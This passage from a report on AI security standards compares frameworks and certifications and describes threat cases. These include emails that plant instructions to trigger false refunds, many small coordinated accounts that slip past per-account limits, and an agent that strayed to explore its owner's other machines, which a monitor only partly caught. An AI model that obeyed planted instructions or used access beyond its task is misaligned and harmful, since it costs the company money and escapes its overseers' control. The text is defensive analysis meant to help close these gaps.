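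Fraud teams at banks have linked accounts in this way for years, but none of the eight frameworks clearly calls for it here. A usable requirement might read: "Identify accounts that appear to have a common controller, total their requests, and investigate any group above a stated number." The provider could test it by having colleagues run a hundred low-volume accounts and checking whether the monitoring team connects them. False alarms would be a real problem, since a university class may also send similar prompts from many accounts. Anthropic says it has built tools to detect coordinated activity and shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers. Some of the accounts it describes reached Claude through outside cloud platforms, so a requirement that covered only the provider's own API would miss part of the traffic.

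In the third case, an outsider tricks a program into misusing its own authority, a problem Norm Hardy described in 1988 as the "confused deputy". The classic remedy is to make the program act with the authority of whoever made the request, which requires knowing who that is. A language model that reads an email can't reliably separate the request from the email's text, so the remedy works only if the company applies it outside the model.

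The order system could accept refunds only for an existing order placed by the customer in the conversation, and only up to $50 without a person's approval. These rules apply least privilege and separation of duties. They would block the refund for an order that nobody placed, but not false refunds on real orders. If 200 customers a day sent emails with planted instructions, the company could lose 200 × $50 = $10,000 a day without breaking the $50 rule. Request limits that apply only to single accounts have the same fault. A daily limit on the total of all automatic refunds would fix this. The older controls can limit the damage if the mapper fills in the right amounts, even though they can't stop the model from following the instruction.

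Better use of an old control, AC-6, would have prevented the clearest incident of an agent straying. If the agent had had its own identity, with access to only one machine, it would have failed to explore its owner's other machines, just as it failed on the colleagues' machines. A crosswalk that links the fourth case to AC-6 should therefore specify that an agent doesn't inherit its user's permissions.

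Some tasks do need wide access, and the older controls leave a larger gap for these. Monitoring for unusual behaviour requires a record of usual behaviour. An engineer builds up that record over months, but an agent's past behaviour may be a poor guide if its task changes daily. The monitor then has to compare the agent's actions with its assigned task, so someone has to describe the task in enough detail to show which actions fall outside it.

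OpenAI tested the new monitor by replaying situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more unwanted actions than the earlier safeguards had. OpenAI judged all the actions it missed to be of low severity, including the exploration of the owner's other machines. OpenAI gives no detection rate, so a company writing a testable requirement for the fourth case can copy the method but has to set its own pass mark.

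## How to judge whether several linked standards cover one system

None of the eight frameworks has specific requirements against all four kinds of authorized-access abuse, but each kind is covered by a specific requirement in at least two frameworks. A company might therefore hope to cover its system by adopting several standards and linking them with crosswalks. The alternative is a unified standard, which sets every requirement for the system in a single document.

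### The case for modular standards

Modular standards let specialists update each part at its own pace. AIUC-1, the certification for AI agents, has editions named by quarter, while ISO/IEC 42001 has not changed since December 2023. In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. Dhiman notes that the timing of those duties changed far more than their content. A company that keeps separate documents for its legal duties, risk method and management system therefore only had to update some dates.

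Often nobody maintains the links between standards, even when specialists maintain the standards themselves. The table on NIST's site that maps the AI RMF to ISO/IEC 42001 still relies on a draft from 2023. Whenever any of the standards has a new edition, someone has to recheck more rows of the crosswalk. Modular standards therefore shift part of the work from their editors to the people who update the crosswalk.

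A second benefit is that one piece of evidence can serve several audits. Dhiman finds that ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the AI Act share five broad expectations: governance throughout a system's life, risk management as the central activity, documentation, human oversight and attention to suppliers. In his example, a bank that uses AI to score credit applicants can use one set of model documents, bias and performance tests, decision logs and impact assessments for its certification audit, its own risk managers and its legal assessment. Schellman, an audit firm with a commercial interest in the advice, also recommends collecting evidence this way. Reusing evidence plausibly saves work because much of the paperwork overlaps. But all five expectations concern how an organization works, and a company could meet them without limiting the refunds its assistant can issue.

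Crosswalks also make gaps visible, as supporters argue, if the mapper compared every pair of items in the stated scope, but the mapper can't oblige anyone to fill them. Suppose a table shows that no standard requires an AI provider to add up requests from accounts under common control. That gap remains until ISO or NIST adds a requirement, a company writes its own rule, a customer demands one in a contract, or a legislature passes a law.

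### The case for one unified standard

With a unified standard, one body decides what counts as part of the system, keeps a single list of threats and is responsible for any gaps. If a company found that the standard set no limit on total refunds, for example, it would know whom to ask for one.

European standards bodies are writing a document of this kind for one legal duty. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, and EN 18286 is meant to set out how. In a webinar on 21 July 2026, the British Standards Institution (BSI, 2026; not the German office behind AIC4) explained that existing standards don't match Article 17's duties as written. For example, the article requires a strategy for complying with the Act, and BSI finds none in ISO/IEC 42001 or in ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. EN 18286 follows the structure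 of the article, so providers should have less work matching the standard to their legal duties.

But such a standard takes time to write. EN 18286 was still unpublished on the day of the webinar, 12 days before most high-risk duties were originally due to start. Dhiman reports that one of the stated reasons for postponing them was that supporting standards were late.

A unified standard can also miss threats that cross its chapters, because different experts usually write different chapters. MITRE's SAFE-AI is a single table from one organization, but it assigns signature checks to the AI platform rather than the model. The AI Controls Matrix has a domain for model security, but the controls that prevent someone from copying the weights are in other domains. A provider that met EN 18286 in full would still have to look elsewhere for cybersecurity, which is in Article 15. One editor can fix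 such gaps more easily than several separate bodies can, but if that editor overlooks a threat altogether, every user of the standard inherits the omission, as happens with a hub catalogue.

A company can write its own system definition and threat list, the two most useful features of a unified standard, and then search modular standards for suitable requirements. It can't create a body with authority over all those standards, but it can make a named person responsible for each threat. This is the better approach for most companies today, because they will have to combine documents anyway.

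### Why matched rows are not interchangeable

A company that combines documents can't substitute one for another just because they match. Dhiman finds that ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and the AI Act still differ in their legal status, what they govern and how they define risk. His bank example shows what each difference means in practice.

The bank's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that its management system conforms to the standard, not that its credit-scoring system complies with the AI Act. Dhiman calls treating the certificate as proof of compliance a "category error with liability consequences". Under Article 40 of the Act, a company that conforms to a harmonized standard is presumed to meet the duties which that standard covers, but only if the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal for that purpose. CEN, a European standards body, has adopted the ISO standard as *EN ISO/IEC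 42001:2026* (2026), but adoption alone doesn't create this presumption.

The evidence the bank needs depends on what each document governs. A bank-wide policy on data quality could satisfy an ISO control, but Article 10 of the Act requires data governance for the particular high-risk system, so the bank also needs records about the data behind its credit scores. A crosswalk can correctly link the ISO control to Article 10, but the bank still has to collect those records separately.

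Even a careful comparison can be unclear about what a framework governs. Dhiman describes the AI RMF in one table as governing the risk-management function and in another as governing the AI system in its context of use. A mapper who followed the first description might accept a general procedure as evidence for a NIST outcome, while one who followed the second would ask for results from the system itself.

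The documents can also lead to different conclusions about risk. The Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so the bank's system is legally high-risk however well it performs in tests. Someone following the AI RMF might measure the same system and find little remaining risk. Dhiman recommends keeping both conclusions, along with the bank's own assessment under the ISO standard. Averaging them would be a mistake, because the bank's legal duties still apply when the system tests well.

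Dhiman's proposed taxonomy has five layers for comparing the documents (purpose, subject, risk, controls and evidence) and eight domains of shared content, such as data governance and human oversight. Nobody has tested it in the field. His two worked examples show how it is meant to work, but not whether it reveals gaps that other methods miss. He suggests testing it on a set of real systems by counting the duplicated controls it removes and the gaps it reveals, then comparing the results with those of organizations that handle each framework separately.

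The domains are also too broad to replace a threat list. One domain combines robustness, accuracy and security. An employee who copies weights and an email that triggers a refund would probably both fall under it, although they need very different controls.

### What an ISO certificate and a STAR for AI listing attest

Companies often answer questions about a particular threat by sending a certificate, so it helps to know what the auditor checked. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has two stages, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. Auditors first review the documents and design of the AI management system, and then how well it works in operation. *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System*, a page by the certification body ERM CVS, explains that the certificate gives assurance about the management system at the time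 of the audit and doesn't guarantee specific AI performance. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. This should make their audits more consistent, but the audits still don't test a product's security.

A customer also needs the company's Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls the company applies. According to the audit firm CertPro, the statement must give a reason for any control the company leaves out.

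A company can hold security certificates and still have a serious security failure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of SolarWinds, a software company that held ISO 27001 and SOC 2 attestations throughout the period when its build pipeline, the system that turns source code into finished software, was compromised. Customers could not rely on those attestations as proof that its updates were safe.

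The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI programme adds a public listing based on the AI Controls Matrix. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the programme's two levels. The table compares them with the ISO documents.

| Evidence | Who checks it | What a customer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body | The company had a conforming AI management system, within the stated scope, at the time of the audit |
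| Statement of Applicability | The company writes it and auditors review it | Which controls the company applies, and why it excludes the others |
| STAR for AI Level 1, self-assessment | Nobody outside the company | How the company says it implements the matrix's controls |
| STAR for AI Level 1, Valid-AI-ted | The Alliance's software | The company's answers reached the Alliance's pass mark |
| STAR for AI Level 2, certification | A certification body, as part of an ISO audit | An auditor also assessed controls from the matrix |
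| STAR for AI Level 2, attestation | An auditor, as an extension of a SOC 2 report | The auditor examined the design and operation of the company's AI controls |

Valid-AI-ted is an automated check of the company's answers to the matrix's questionnaire. At the badge's launch, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) said that it indicates completeness, clarity and "governance maturity". The software can reject a vague answer, but it can't verify that a confident, detailed one is true. The Alliance's page also says this route leads to "STAR for AI Level 1 certification", even though no third party audits the company. A customer who sees the word "certification" should therefore check which level it is.

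The meaning of Level 2 has changed since its launch. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) describes an initial version that consisted of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and a Valid-AI-ted score. None of these required an auditor to check the matrix's controls. A company could also answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if it documented the gaps and gave a plan and target date for fixing them. Microsoft says its Level 2 certification for Microsoft 365 includes its published questionnaires.

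In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance gave auditors a larger role in the process. Its *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification* (2026) sets conditions for certification bodies that assess the matrix during an ISO audit. The *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) gives auditors a maturity model for scoring how well a company implements and manages the controls. The *Submission Guide* (2026) requires the auditor, rather than the company, to submit a Level 2 certification to the registry.

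Catugal (2026) reports in *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level* that the Alliance relaunched Level 2 on 12 November. A company can now combine the matrix with ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 or both, and it needs a Valid-AI-ted questionnaire in each case. The separate attestation route builds on SOC 2. The Alliance lists the same Level 2 badge for every route, so a company with the badge may have no certified AI management system. Customers should ask which route a company took and which services the audit covered. They should also ask when the company took that route, because a listing from 2025 may rest on weaker checks than one from late 2026.

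### Two failures that appear only in combination

Each standard can be sound, and each certificate genuine, while the combination leaves a system unprotected.

A subject is left uncovered when each standard a company follows defers to another that the company hasn't adopted. Suppose a company holds an AIUC-1 certificate, follows the AI RMF, and wants to know what it must do to restore its assistant after a server failure. Bregkou explains that AIUC-1 and NIST's AI frameworks both leave business continuity to other documents, such as ISO 27001 and SP 800-53. If the company has adopted none of these, no requirement for restoring the assistant applies to it, even though both frameworks refer to good ones.

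Two teams in one company can leave a gap between their policies. The security team may write in its ISO 27001 policy that the AI team handles risks from AI, while the AI team writes that the security team handles access. Neither then decides what an AI assistant may do in the company's order system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that ISO 27001 wasn't written with AI systems in mind, so the security team can't rely on it to settle the matter.

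Certificates fail on scope when they cover different parts of the system. BSI warns that a company's ISO 27001 scope doesn't automatically extend to AI governance and that ISO/IEC 42001 needs a separate scope statement. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* answers a question about certifying a single department by describing the standard's concept of an organization as quite flexible. A narrow scope is legitimate, but the customer has to know what it is. Registry listings can make the scope harder to see. Lagonsin (2026), in *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry*, reports that companies on the registry can now add an AIUC-1 mark to their listing, so one page may show marks that apply to different services.

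The error comes from adding up topics and components separately. If certificate *i* covers a set of topics *T*ᵢ for a set of components *C*ᵢ, the certificates together cover only

(*T*₁ × *C*₁) ∪ (*T*₂ × *C*₂) ∪ …

*T*₁ × *C*₁ means every pairing of one of the first certificate's topics with one of its components. Suppose a system has four components and needs protection on ten topics, which makes 40 pairs. One certificate covers five topics for two components, and another covers the other five topics for the other two components. Each covers ten pairs, so together they cover 20 of the 40. Someone who checked topics and components separately would find all ten topics and all four components covered, and might report full coverage when the true figure is 50%.

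### A procedure for assessing the combination

To avoid both failures, an assessor can start from the system and its threats and bring in the standards afterwards.

1. Fix one system boundary. List every component, supplier and group of people that the system depends on, including any other system it can change. For the customer-service assistant, this means the rented model, the mailbox, the order system, the logs and the staff who maintain them.
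2. Write one threat list. Combine entries from OWASP and ATLAS with accidents, disputes with suppliers and abuse of valid access. Describe each threat as an event, such as "a planted instruction triggers a refund", because a broad heading such as "access control" would match too much. Finish the list before looking for controls, so that nobody leaves out a threat for lack of a control.
3. Name the requirement and owner for each threat. The requirement can come from a standard, a contract or the company's own rules, but it must ask for an action against this threat. The owner should be a person who can change the control. If a supplier operates it, someone at the company should own the contract.
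4. Follow every deferral to a requirement in force. At each step, check that the company has adopted the next document, that its Statement of Applicability includes the control, and that the scope includes the component. If the trail ends at a document the company hasn't adopted, or returns to one already checked, record a gap.
5. Record strength and framework versions. Write down any value that determines whether the control would work, such as a refund limit, and the attacker it is meant to stop. If the requirement comes from an overlay, cite the overlay's text as well as the control number.
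6. Attach test evidence. Record who tried to cause the harm, how they did it, what happened, and which version of the model and software they tested. An audit report showing that staff followed a procedure is useful, but it belongs under step 4.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) show how to make parts of such an assessment repeatable. They fix one version of a project's files and one release of ATLAS. An assessor inspects evidence such as configuration files and scan reports, and scores each control from 0 to 3. Fixed rules then convert the scores into a feasibility level, also from 0 to 3, for each attack technique. Two assessors who agree on the scores will get the same result. People still have to assign the scores and decide which controls count towards each ATLAS mitigation, but the method makes those judgements easier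 to check.

Huang and colleagues tried the method on five open-source AI projects, then recalculated the results as if a chosen group of controls had the highest score. For KServe, which runs AI models as a service, a summary index of feasibility and impact fell from 198 to 184 (about 7%), and the number of techniques at the lowest feasibility level rose from two to nine. The worst-case risk didn't change, because it depended on missing controls outside the chosen group. A company that reported only the index could claim progress even though its easiest route of attack was still open.

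These figures come from changing scores, not from attacking the projects. They show how the rules respond to stronger controls, so a company would still need the tests in step 6.

### The procedure applied to an invented company

The following numbers are invented for illustration. The company with the customer-service assistant lists 20 threats. It holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the assistant and an ISO 27001 certificate for its head-office network. It follows the AI RMF but has never adopted SP 800-53. Its staff apply the six steps and group the threats by where the search ended.

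| Where the search ended | Threats | Number |
|---|---|---|
| No mapped control | Many small false refunds that add up; a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model | 2 |
| Only a general duty, such as assessing risks | Wrong advice about refund rights; an assistant that strays from its task; an unannounced model update; a poisoned help article; a runaway bill for model use | 5 |
| A specific requirement, but not in force within the boundary | Theft of the key to the model service; a long server failure; takeover of an order-system administrator's account; theft of the order database | 4 |
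| A requirement in force, but no test | Use of a former employee's account; a tampered software update; deletion of logs | 3 |
| A requirement in force and a test that the control passed | A refund for an order nobody placed; a refund above $50 without approval; disclosure of another customer's order; disclosure of the assistant's hidden instructions; instructions hidden in an attachment; abusive replies that a customer provokes | 6 |

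The four threats in the third row show both kinds of combined failure. For the stolen key and the server failure, the AI RMF defers to SP 800-53, but the company had never adopted the controls there. For the two threats to the order system, the crosswalk led to suitable ISO 27001 controls, but the certificate covers only the head-office network.

The company can now calculate four coverage figures from one list of threats.

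| Test for counting a threat as covered | Threats that pass | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| It has a mapped control | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| It has a specific requirement | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| That requirement is in force within the boundary | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| There is also evidence from a successful test | 6 of 20 | 30% |

Coverage falls from 90% to 30% without any change to the system. Both figures are correct, but the first alone would badly mislead a customer who asks whether the company is protected. The company should publish all four figures, because each drop requires different work. If it extended its ISO 27001 controls to the order system, the third figure would rise to 11 of 20, or 55%. Adopting suitable controls for the key and the server failure would then raise it to 65%. The last figure would stay at 30% until someone tested the new controls.

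The company should also publish the threat list with its results and give a reason for every later deletion, because deleting threats can raise the figures without making the system safer. If it dropped the two threats with no mapped control, its first figure would rise from 90% to 100% and its last from 30% to 33%.

Test evidence can go out of date quickly. The order system enforces the rules against the first three threats in the last group, so those test results should still hold if the provider replaces the model. The results for the other three depend on how the model responds, so after a replacement the company should set them aside until it has repeated the tests. Tested coverage would then drop to three of 20, or 15%, in the meantime.

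These percentages don't show which threat to deal with first, because each threat counts equally. The many small false refunds are only one of the 20 threats, but they could cost the company $10,000 a day. The company should start with a daily cap on all automatic refunds, even though its certificates don't require one, because a cap would probably be cheap to add and easy to test.
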